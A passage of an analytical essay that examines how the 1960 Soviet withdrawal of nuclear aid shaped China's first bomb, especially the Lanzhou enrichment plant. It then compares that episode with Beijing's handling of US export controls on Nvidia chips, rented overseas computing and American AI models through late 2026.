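Despite the Soviet withdrawal, China tested a nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964, five years and four months after the letter withholding the teaching model. The uranium came from a plant that Soviet engineers had designed and partly equipped. The withdrawal still did real damage, though much more to some parts of the programme than to others, because Soviet engineers had almost finished some projects and barely started others.

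### Thirty projects

Of the 30 nuclear projects that Moscow had promised to help build, nine were complete by September 1960. Shen and Xia report that nine had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. If all of these were unfinished, China carried on with the other twelve. Designs were complete or nearly complete for sixteen projects, and equipment for thirteen, so at least three had a usable design but lacked the machines. Even with a good design, Chinese engineers often had to start over because they had not yet mastered the key technology.

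These figures come from Chinese sources, including a letter to Shen from an editor of the official history of the nuclear industry and a defence ministry document of May 1963, when relations with Moscow were very bad. They are probably about right, but they count every project equally. China could make a bomb without a plutonium reactor, as long as it had an enrichment plant.

The plutonium reactor was among the projects the withdrawal hurt most. According to *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), the US Foreign Broadcast Information Service's translation of the official history, workers at the site in Gansu province, in the north-west, had dug the foundations and poured a concrete base by August 1960. Designers had finished 60 to 70 per cent of the construction drawings, but Moscow had sent only a small part of the equipment and none of the key components. The nuclear ministry stopped work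 on the reactor and moved the reactor's people and materials to enrichment. The reactor first sustained a chain reaction in October 1966, two years after China's first nuclear test.

### The Lanzhou plant

Work on the enrichment plant at Lanzhou, also in Gansu, was much further along. NSI (2021), an American research firm, describes the building as complete and largely equipped when the Soviet experts left. The official history gives mostly the same account but adds that some important components never arrived. American intelligence had spotted the plant in September 1959, when construction was well advanced. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it was still unclear in early 1963 how much of the later work the builders had done before the Soviet withdrawal.

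The plant was so far along partly because the Chinese had seen the withdrawal coming. After the June 1959 letter, the nuclear ministry hurried to install the diffusion machines while Soviet engineers were still there to learn from. Moscow was sending the machines in 13 batches, according to Zhang. The builders finished the main hall on 18 December 1959, but the Soviet engineers said it was too dirty for the machines and would take more than a month to clean. More than 1,400 people then scrubbed it for 24 hours, and installation began on 27 December. The official history ends this story with toasts to Mao Zedong Thought and may have embellished it.

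The last Soviet experts left Lanzhou on 3 August 1960. They took some technical papers with them and burned others. In January 1961 a vice-minister moved to the plant and organised more than 20 groups to inspect it. The groups found 1,395 problems, but they also concluded that the design was sound and all the main equipment was there, which was much better than some of the staff had feared.

Many of the problems were leaks. Uranium hexafluoride becomes highly corrosive when it meets water, including the moisture in air, so the machines and several kilometres of pipe had to hold a vacuum. Workers replaced more than 5,000 valves and stopped more than 10,000 leaks. At the end of 1961 they began testing ten machines, and by November 1962 they had assembled the whole plant. Factories and institutes in 22 cities supplied more than 400,000 instruments and parts.

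The plant also needed uranium hexafluoride to enrich. Moscow had promised to supply the first batch, but in June 1960 it refused to provide the technology for making the compound. China instead used a pilot facility near Beijing, which, according to Zhang, had two simple stoves, each two metres high and less than half a metre across. A test line produced 3.4 kilograms that October, and by October 1963 the facility had made 18.5 tonnes.

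That amount contained about 12.5 tonnes of natural uranium. If the Lanzhou plant left 0.3 to 0.4 per cent uranium-235 in its waste, the range Zhang uses in his estimates, it could have extracted between 43 and 57 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, minus whatever stayed in the pipes. Lanzhou had already produced weapon-grade uranium from the pilot facility's output by the time a full-sized hexafluoride factory made its first delivery in February 1964.

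The porous barriers, which Moscow had not taught China to make, were harder to replace. Qian Sanqiang, a physicist and vice-minister, organised researchers from the Academy of Sciences, several ministries (including textiles) and Fudan University in Shanghai. According to the official history, they developed two working types in two years. Making barriers in quantity took longer. Builders laid the foundations of a factory in April 1965, and it produced its first acceptable batch in January 1967.

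The official history gives no date for the installation of Chinese barriers at Lanzhou. The factory that made them opened three years after the plant first produced weapon-grade uranium, so the uranium in the first bomb probably passed mostly through Soviet barriers. If so, the missing technology threatened China's later production more than its first test.

The Soviet plan for starting the plant was too slow for a test in 1964. Chinese theorists divided the machines into nine groups and worked out how to draw off finished uranium once five groups were running, half a year sooner than under the Soviet plan. The fifth group started in December 1963. At 11:05 a.m. on 14 January 1964, operators opened the valves and collected uranium enriched to 90 per cent. A workshop at Jiuquan, also in Gansu, made the first bomb core in May.

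### What Moscow could not take back

The operators had learned much of this from Soviet teachers. Moscow would not let Chinese trainees into its own diffusion plants, so in 1958 China began building a diffusion laboratory in Beijing, where Soviet experts came to teach. By the time the experts left, 595 key staff at Lanzhou had a basic understanding of the technology. The laboratory's staff later understood the process well enough to predict how quickly the concentration of uranium-235 would rise as the fifth group started, and their predictions matched the measurements well.

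About 260 Chinese had also trained in nuclear engineering and design. The research reactor at Tuoli and the instruments around it stayed in China, and bomb designers borrowed the institute's equipment for neutron experiments. The Soviet R-2 missile stayed too, and China began producing a copy in 1962.

Some of what Moscow left behind was less useful than it looked. According to *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024), the 1957 accord also promised a sample of a "layer-cake" bomb, in which layers of fusion fuel increase the power of an atomic bomb. The sample never came, but Chinese physicists obtained an incomplete version of the design, possibly from Soviet experts. They studied it for about a year and concluded that it could not lead to a true hydrogen bomb. They then developed their own design and tested it in December 1966, two years and two months after their first atomic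 bomb, a shorter interval than any other country had managed. By then China could evidently do without Soviet help, though many of the institutions doing the work dated from the years of Soviet aid.

### How much the Soviet Union contributed

Khrushchev thought the Soviet contribution was decisive. On 3 October 1964, days before the test, he told the Japanese politician Aiichiro Fujiyama that China would be able to set off a nuclear explosion. Ichikawa quotes him as explaining, "We provided them with the equipment for producing nuclear fuel." The Soviet Union did provide such equipment for Lanzhou, but Khrushchev's claim to have kept no secrets was false.

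Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng (2009), of China's National University of Defense Technology, wrote the Chinese study that found Moscow had withheld the barrier technology. As Shen and Xia quote them, they also found that Moscow did transfer advanced technology for the research reactor, and that China had to work out how to make nuclear fuel elements by itself, from the design to the installation of the equipment.

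*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, an article in a defence journal, uses the same study to argue that China did not depend on Soviet aid at all. Soviet officials claimed to have saved China at least 15 years, but the article replies that, according to Liu and Liu, the programme was still on course for a test in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviet departure. This shows only that China could finish without further help. When the Soviets left, it already had a nearly complete enrichment plant, hundreds of people trained to run it and some knowledge of how a bomb worked. The article also dates the Soviet experts' departure to June 1959, more than a year too early.

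Shen and Xia reach almost the opposite conclusion. They argue that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six nuclear agreements it signed with Moscow, and they think the withdrawal slowed the programme considerably. Their judgement fits the evidence from Lanzhou best. China took more than three years to finish and start a plant that already had its main machines, so designing and building the machines as well would surely have taken much longer. Still, nobody can test the Soviet figure of 15 years, which would put a Chinese bomb without Soviet aid in 1979 or later.

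### Did the cut-off speed up the bomb?

China tested its bomb three months after the ministry's five-year target for mastering the technology, so by that measure it was roughly on time. The test also came well within the eight years that Zhou Enlai had allowed in July 1959, but this doesn't show that the withdrawal made the Chinese work faster, because the eight years were for having bombs in stock, which is harder than testing one.

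Beating Zhou's target would prove little, because he set it after Moscow had refused the bomb design and had good reason to be cautious. A more useful comparison is with a programme that kept receiving Soviet help. The best available evidence on that is the June 1959 letter, in which Moscow estimated that China would need at least two more years to produce fissile material, which meant mid-1961 at the earliest. Lanzhou produced its first weapon-grade uranium about two years and seven months after that. The famine caused some of the delay, and the Soviet estimate may have been optimistic, but it is hard to see that the withdrawal sped up the programme.

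In one small exception, fear of losing the Soviet engineers sped up the installation of the first machines at Lanzhou by a few weeks in December 1959.

The cut-off could also have helped by making the bomb a higher priority. Shen and Xia think it may have strengthened Mao's determination. But guidelines of July 1958, when Moscow was still promising the teaching model, already stated that other national projects "will have to take second place" to nuclear weapons. The strongest push came more than two years after the withdrawal. In November 1962 the leadership set up a commission of Zhou, seven vice-premiers and seven ministers to oversee the bomb, and in December it approved a plan to test one in 1964. Postponing the plutonium reactor also helped Lanzhou, but China did this to cope with the loss of Soviet equipment, and with that equipment it might have had both the reactor and Lanzhou.

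### The cost during the famine

Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, writes that China continued to spend lavishly on nuclear weapons through the Great Leap Forward while at least 30 million people starved, and that many government officials opposed continuing the programme. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* puts the programme's total cost at about 10.7 billion yuan in 1957 prices.

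Some staff at the Lanzhou plant thought of going home to farm after the Soviet engineers left. The leadership gave the plant's employees preferential supplies, and Gansu and the city of Lanzhou guaranteed them cooking oil and meat. Gansu had one of the highest famine death rates of any province. The official history presents the food as a sign of the party's concern for its workers and does not mention the people who went without.

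The withdrawal caused only part of this cost. Mao had decided to build a bomb long before, and China would have been paying for Soviet equipment during the famine if Moscow had kept sending it. But replacing Soviet supplies took scarce scientists, metal and factory time, and Mao chose to use them for this rather than postpone the bomb.

### What Moscow got in return

Moscow gained some time. If the withdrawal delayed China by even a year or two, it may have pushed the first Chinese test past the partial test ban of August 1963. A Chinese test of a Soviet-designed bomb during the negotiations would have been very awkward for Khrushchev. By withholding the model, he also avoided the risk that the West would discover it.

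Moscow did not get a more obedient ally. China went on attacking Soviet doctrine after the recall, and in 1963 it publicly denounced the test ban. The Soviet diplomat Aleksei Brezhnev thought that Moscow had lost its leverage by refusing China the bomb, and that the refusal came too late to stop the Chinese programme. He was right about the timing. His point about leverage is truer of the recall than of the refusal, because in June 1959 Moscow still had the model bomb and equipment to deliver, and specialists to withdraw. It lost most of its remaining leverage when it recalled the specialists the following summer.

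### When suppliers gain influence

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that a supplier or customer has power over a trading partner that would suffer if the trade were interrupted. The power grows with the size of the partner's loss and with how long and painful it would be to adjust. His main example was Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours. By 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for a tiny share of Germany's.

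Although China had no other source of nuclear equipment in 1959, it needed most of the Lanzhou machines only once, so each delivery reduced what Moscow could threaten to withhold. Bulgaria's position was different because its farmers had a crop to sell every year. The Lanzhou plant did have a continuing need for uranium hexafluoride and replacement barriers, but China made a first sample of the hexafluoride in a few months and developed the barriers in about two years. After that, an offer to resume supplies was worth much less. Rented computing and AI models on a supplier's servers are more like the Bulgarian export market, because the customer needs them every day.

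In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), the American political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that governments often use economic pressure where it works badly because they are readiest to threaten rivals, which concede less than allies would. A rival expects more disputes than an ally does, so it worries more that giving way now will weaken it in the next one and invite further demands.

China was still formally a Soviet ally in 1960, but Drezner's argument depends on whether the two sides expected more conflict. By that July, Nie Rongzhen clearly did. His instruction to stop pressing Moscow for overdue deliveries reflects the attitude Drezner would predict. However, the case is a poor test of Drezner's theory because Moscow never named a concession China could refuse.

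In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), Gene Gerzhoy studied a different kind of pressure, the threat to withdraw military protection from an ally. He argued that this threat can make the ally give up nuclear weapons if it depends on the protection and trusts that the protection will continue if it complies. His main case is West Germany, which relied on American troops and signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. South Korea was in a similar position when it cancelled, under American pressure, the purchase of a French reprocessing plant in 1976.

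In the letter withholding the bomb, Khrushchev promised to keep protecting China with Soviet nuclear weapons. A threat to end that protection would have been stronger in principle, since China faced the United States across the Taiwan Strait, but it would probably have failed. China had a huge army and no Soviet garrison to lose, and the threat might only have convinced Mao that he was right not to rely on a Soviet bomb.

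The best support for Brezhnev comes from research on the effects of nuclear aid. In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), Matthew Kroenig found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received weapon-grade material or help with bomb design, enrichment or reprocessing. Such help lets them "leapfrog technical design stages" and learn from experienced scientists. Governments that ask for it usually want a bomb already, so the aid may not explain all of the difference. But in China's case, it is easy to trace how Soviet machines helped produce uranium.

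Kroenig's findings suggest that Moscow's most important decision was agreeing in August 1956 to supply the enrichment plant, almost three years before it refused to supply a sample bomb. Refusing the plant would probably have delayed a Chinese bomb far longer than withholding the sample did. It would also have given Moscow less influence in the meantime, because China would have had much less Soviet help to lose.

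## What China has done with American chips and models that could be cut off

American companies have sold China AI chips, rented it computing power and let its developers use their models, and they have since stopped or restricted all three. What Chinese officials and companies do is a better test of the competing views than speeches about self-reliance. If Beijing sees access to foreign technology mainly as a way for suppliers to control China, it should refuse American products even when Chinese ones are worse, and be strictest about rented computing and models on American servers, which the supplier can cut off at once. If Beijing takes foreign technology when it is useful, it should buy limited amounts of what Chinese firms cannot make while supporting Chinese substitutes. If Beijing cares most about the terms, it should buy more when they improve.

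Any Chinese caution about American chips and models could come from the memory of 1960 or from the more recent American controls. Xi Jinping was seven when the Soviet specialists left, so he has known about the recall for his whole career. Officials should have been wary of American chips long before Washington restricted them if that memory was the main cause, and only afterwards if the controls were.

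The recent experience began in April 2018, when Washington cut ZTE off from American components for breaking a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE had to halt most of its business. It got its supplies back in July after paying $1 billion, putting another $400 million in escrow and replacing its board. Washington used supply as leverage much more clearly than Moscow had in 1959. Huawei, a larger Chinese telecommunications company, had no similar way to regain its supplies. Washington restricted sales to it in 2019, and in 2020 stopped foreign factories that used American tools from making its most advanced chips. A Chinese official who remembered only these years would know of one case of leverage and one of denial, even without considering the Soviet withdrawal.

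### From the first controls to the H20

In late August 2022 the US government told Nvidia, the American company whose chips train most leading AI models, and its competitor AMD that it was limiting their exports to China. A general rule followed on 7 October, covering advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). Until then, Chinese companies had bought Nvidia's best products freely, and Beijing had let them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said the company once had 95 per cent of the Chinese market.

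Nvidia designed two weaker chips for China, the A800 and H800, which Washington banned in October 2023. Nvidia then produced the H20, which calculated much more slowly but had fast memory, so it was better suited to running models than to training them. In April 2025 Washington required a licence for the H20 too, and Chinese customers had then lost three successive groups of products in less than three years. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell.

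The Trump administration reversed itself in July 2025 and said that Nvidia could sell the H20 again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the United States would not sell China its best chips, but would sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them. He was presenting the purpose of the sale as creating the kind of dependence on foreign equipment that Nie Rongzhen had worried would become a habit in China in 1960.

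On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip that could let someone track or disable it. Nvidia denied that there were any. Regulators then pressed Chinese companies not to buy the chip. According to Bloomberg, they had already been informally discouraging purchases in September 2024. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that some senior officials had found Lutnick's remarks insulting. According to the same newspaper, the internet regulator told the largest technology companies in September 2025 to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China.

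The remark probably hardened Beijing's attitude, but Beijing had other reasons for it. Members of the US Congress had proposed requiring location tracking in exported chips, which made the security complaint more plausible. Huawei was also selling its own AI chips by then, and the H20 was weak enough that China lost less by refusing it than it would have by refusing a better chip.

### The H200

In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a better chip than the H20 and the most powerful AI chip on the market until late 2024. If Beijing had turned down the H20 only because it was a poor product, it should have welcomed the H200.

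The terms made the chip less attractive. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, the US Commerce Department would judge each licence application separately instead of presuming refusal. Exporters could not fill a Chinese order if doing so would delay an American one, and could send China no more than half the number of chips they had shipped to customers in the United States. They had to name any remote users in China. Before each shipment left the United States, an American laboratory had to test samples from it. The bureau said it was acting because of the need to maintain American "technological superiority".

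A Chinese buyer who accepted these terms would always come second to American customers and would have to tell Washington something about how it used the chips. The laboratory test was unlikely to reassure anyone in Beijing who already feared tampering.

By May, Washington had approved about ten Chinese firms to buy Nvidia's H200 chip, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Beijing was slower to approve purchases, each of which needed the consent of its state planning agency. Nvidia said that month that it had earned nothing from the H200 in China and did not know whether China would allow any in.

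In early July Beijing told several companies that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200 chips. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) relays a report that the total might be below 200,000, and that each company would have to say how many chips it needed and why. Each would also have to explain why a Chinese chip would not do, according to Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026). Feng quotes analysts who called the decision a "middle-ground solution" that bought time for Chinese chip makers. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who specialises in export controls, said that Chinese chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon.

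Washington had not improved its published terms between January and July, so better terms cannot easily explain why Beijing partly gave way. More likely, China was so short of computing power that its laboratories badly needed the chips. This favours the view that China takes foreign technology when it is useful.

The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, which draws on the Financial Times. A month earlier, Jeffrey Kessler, an American commerce official, had told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The American licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips. If all ten companies had that allowance, Washington was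 willing to sell up to a million chips, more than five times the number Beijing was considering.

### The chips in Hong Kong

By November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report that cites two unnamed people. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. In August Beijing had been steering companies towards using most of their allowance in Hong Kong, although the city lacks the electricity to run that many chips.

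The chips were already in Hong Kong, which American export rules treat as part of China, so they had passed the main American barrier. Washington could still have objected to a later transfer, and Nvidia could have sent elsewhere any chips it still owned, so if Beijing had mainly feared a sudden cut-off, it had good reason to bring the chips across the border while it could. The delay makes more sense if officials were worried about what a large supply would do to Chinese chip makers, or about the hardware itself.

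Chinese companies wanted more American chips than Beijing allowed. By the end of October, a server with eight Nvidia H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington does not let China buy, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the American rules, with a total list price of over $35 billion. Beijing had blocked a similar product the year before, so the companies may not receive all the cards.

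Other buyers got around the American controls. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power are in China. That is around a million chips if each needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. They rely partly on Chinese customs figures, which show 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan's own figures do. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese total. They acknowledge that the category includes ordinary servers, but average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 for servers from Malaysia and Indonesia suggest that many contained AI chips. The total is uncertain because it also rests on private data. Even a much smaller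 number would mean that many Chinese buyers were willing to rely on American chips with no official support and no guarantee of replacements.

On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company had sold China $2.4 billion of them in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, well below the ceiling Beijing was considering in July.

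It is unclear which government was more responsible for the halt. Nvidia had little reason to keep shipping chips that Beijing would not let in, but it was also under heavy American pressure. Huang had left the company on 12 November after allegations about his private life, including that he had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent, and Washington was asking who at Nvidia had overseen compliance with the export rules. The board reinstated him on 23 November after "input from senior levels of the United States government" (quoted in Tatlow, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security*). Tatlow suggests that the company may now be more closely tied to American policy.

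This weakens the argument that China could rely on American companies to take its side because they want to keep selling to it. Huang's lobbying had helped open the H200 trade, so companies do have some influence. But a company that consults its government about who should run it is unlikely to defy that government to fill a Chinese order.

### Why Beijing held back

Press reports give two main reasons for Beijing's limits on the H200. Large imports of American chips could hold back China's own chip industry, and the hardware might be a cybersecurity risk. Neither reason depends on China's experience with the Soviet Union. South Korea and Japan also protected young industries from foreign competition for decades, though neither had lost Soviet nuclear aid.

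The way Beijing rationed the chips fits the first reason better. It wanted companies to train models on H200s but prioritize Chinese chips for inference, which means running a trained model. Chinese chips are already good enough for much inference work, so this reserves that work for Chinese manufacturers. A government mainly worried about sabotage would hesitate to have the country's best models trained on chips it distrusted. The security concern may still be sincere, since inference exposes more of the public's data.

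Using American chips mainly for training also limits the damage from a later cut-off, because a finished model remains after the training ends, whereas a popular service needs more chips as it gains users. Chen Jing, of a Chinese technology research institute, said in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (Global Times, 2026) that the H20s and H200s already in China could sustain companies' current operations for another six to 12 months. He said building larger clusters for the next generation of models would be harder, because thousands of chips have to work together reliably for months and changing suppliers means adapting the software.

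China's wish to protect its chip industry is hard to separate from its fear of dependence, because a domestic chip industry is also its main protection against a cut-off. The two motives would be easier to tell apart if Chinese chips caught up with American ones, because a government that cared only about having an alternative could let American chips in freely, while one that wanted its own industry to dominate would keep them out.

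Beijing may also have been bargaining. Refusing the H200 showed Washington that permission to buy an older chip was not worth much of a concession, and Beijing may have hoped for the Blackwell instead. The July decision came between Trump's visit to Beijing in May and the Washington summit in September, which would fit this explanation, but the shortage of computing power explains the timing without any secret bargain. Neither government has announced a trade of chip approvals for anything else. Asked about the purchases in July, the Chinese embassy in Washington said that China's position had not changed, that it favoured cooperation for mutual benefit, and that it opposed the "weaponisation" of technological and economic issues.

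### Rented computing

Chinese companies trained models on American chips they could not import by renting them in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. They did so much more readily than one would expect if China feared a cut-off above all else, and there is little sign that Beijing tried to stop them. Laboratories could copy the finished models home without filling Chinese data centres with Nvidia chips, so renting threatened Chinese chipmakers less than the H200s in Hong Kong did.

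In May 2025 Washington announced that it would not enforce the previous administration's worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. Quartz (2026) described how some Chinese companies may then have obtained Blackwell chips through their overseas subsidiaries. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance stating that exporters still needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, even if the chips were going to another country. The bureau said this had been the law since 2023.

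A new rule on 19 November directly addressed renting. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies.

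Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of computing speed. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. ByteDance's August delivery alone was about 13 times as large. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading a Chinese customer's computing across several buildings. Washington also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

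Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, a period of 90 days, to obtain a licence. A laboratory could use that time to finish a training run or copy its work elsewhere. The Soviet specialists at Lanzhou gave less warning. But the three months' notice in the earlier worked example was useful because the customer had other machines to continue on, and many Chinese laboratories are short of machines.

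Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, expects the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The estimate could be too high, because Moonshot has an interest in how governments see the effect of a cutoff and may find substitutes. It still gives some idea of how much one leading laboratory relied on access that Washington could end.

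The effects began before the 90 days were up. Nanos and colleagues write that by 4 December, American server makers had reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they could not ship machines already on order. Operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans for some projects on hold. Chinese companies could still legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad, but Washington could cut off access to chips there more easily than anywhere else.

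China's commerce ministry said the new measures undermined market rules and disrupted supply chains. Beijing was limiting Chinese companies' purchases of American chips at home while objecting to American limits on those companies renting them abroad. These positions are consistent if Beijing wants to decide for itself how much foreign computing Chinese companies use.

### Models on American servers

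Access to American models is a weaker test, because the suppliers had mostly withdrawn it before the Chinese government had to decide anything. OpenAI had never officially offered its services in China, but developers there used its API anyway. In June 2024 the company told them it would block this traffic from 9 July. Chinese companies including Alibaba and Zhipu quickly offered cheap or free use of their own models to developers who switched.

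In September 2025, Anthropic tightened its rules to bar companies majority-owned by firms from countries it did not serve, including China, even if the companies operated abroad. A Chinese-owned business in Singapore could therefore lose access without breaking any rule in Singapore.

China also has its own barriers. Since 2023 it has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to follow its rules on content and registration, and its regulators have not approved ChatGPT. Part of the motive was political censorship, which is unrelated to the risk that a supplier might withdraw, so the absence of American chatbots in China does not show that it refused them because of the Soviet experience.

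On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models were available again on 1 July. Chinese companies probably lost little, because Anthropic had already excluded them. But customers of an American model now have to consider that the government, as well as the company, could cut off their access, and that the company may be unable to prevent this even if it acts in good faith.

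The November rule formally removed one legal barrier, the export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. This has not given China access to the weights of the best American models, because the companies that own them still keep them private. Chinese developers have their own open models, which no American company can switch off, so Beijing can do without American models more easily than without American chips.

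### The memory of 1960 or the record since 2018

The timing suggests that recent experience is the main cause of Chinese caution about chips. The Soviet recall was as well known in China in 2021 as it is now, yet Chinese companies were then buying nearly all their AI chips from Nvidia with Beijing's consent. By September 2024, after Washington had imposed and then widened its controls, Beijing was discouraging purchases of the H20. Memory of the recall cannot by itself explain this change in policy, because it had not changed over the same period. Chinese chips had also improved since 2021, which made it easier for Beijing to be cautious.

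Chinese commentary on the latest cut-offs is consistent with this. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a trade research academy, told the Global Times that Washington "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses". The H20 fits his description of the American record well.

A few writers do make the connection with 1960. Liu (2026), in *Xi Jinping has made China’s hard-tech rise core to his policy*, puts the Soviet withdrawal first in a list of foreign restrictions that he thinks made China more self-reliant. The list also includes China's exclusion from the International Space Station and the confrontation that led to BeiDou. Liu is a commentator, and he does not report that any official cited 1960 when deciding about Nvidia. He also writes that China built its nuclear capability in response to the withdrawal, although the programme was already five years old.

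No public survey, interview or internal document appears to show Chinese decision-makers citing the Soviet recall as a reason for restricting American chips or models. This is only weak evidence that they did not have it in mind, because officials rarely explain such decisions and would have diplomatic reasons not to mention Moscow. Nie's report of July 1960 became public only in 1996, with cuts, so the equivalent papers on the H200 may not appear for a long time.

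Comparing China with other countries does not settle the question either. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which never experienced a Soviet recall, have agreed to buy American AI chips under strict conditions. But they are American partners with no chip industry to protect, so they would probably have been less cautious than China anyway.

The memory of 1960 would add little to an official's estimate of how likely a cut-off is. By the time Trump offered the H200, Washington had interrupted sales of all three previous groups of Nvidia chips. That record already suggests a very unreliable supplier, and counting the Soviet withdrawal as a fourth interruption would leave the proportion at 100 percent. In the earlier worked example, the Soviet case changed the decision only because the other evidence was mixed.

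The official story of China's bomb could matter more for what officials think they should do about the risk of a cutoff than for whether they see it. They have learned from the controls since 2018 that American supply is unreliable, but not whether China can manage without it. The story suggests that it can, because a poor country lost its supplier and succeeded within a few years. If officials believe the version that leaves out most of the Soviet help, they may underestimate how long it will take to replace Nvidia. Beijing's decision to admit some H200s for training suggests that at least some officials are less confident than the story would make them.
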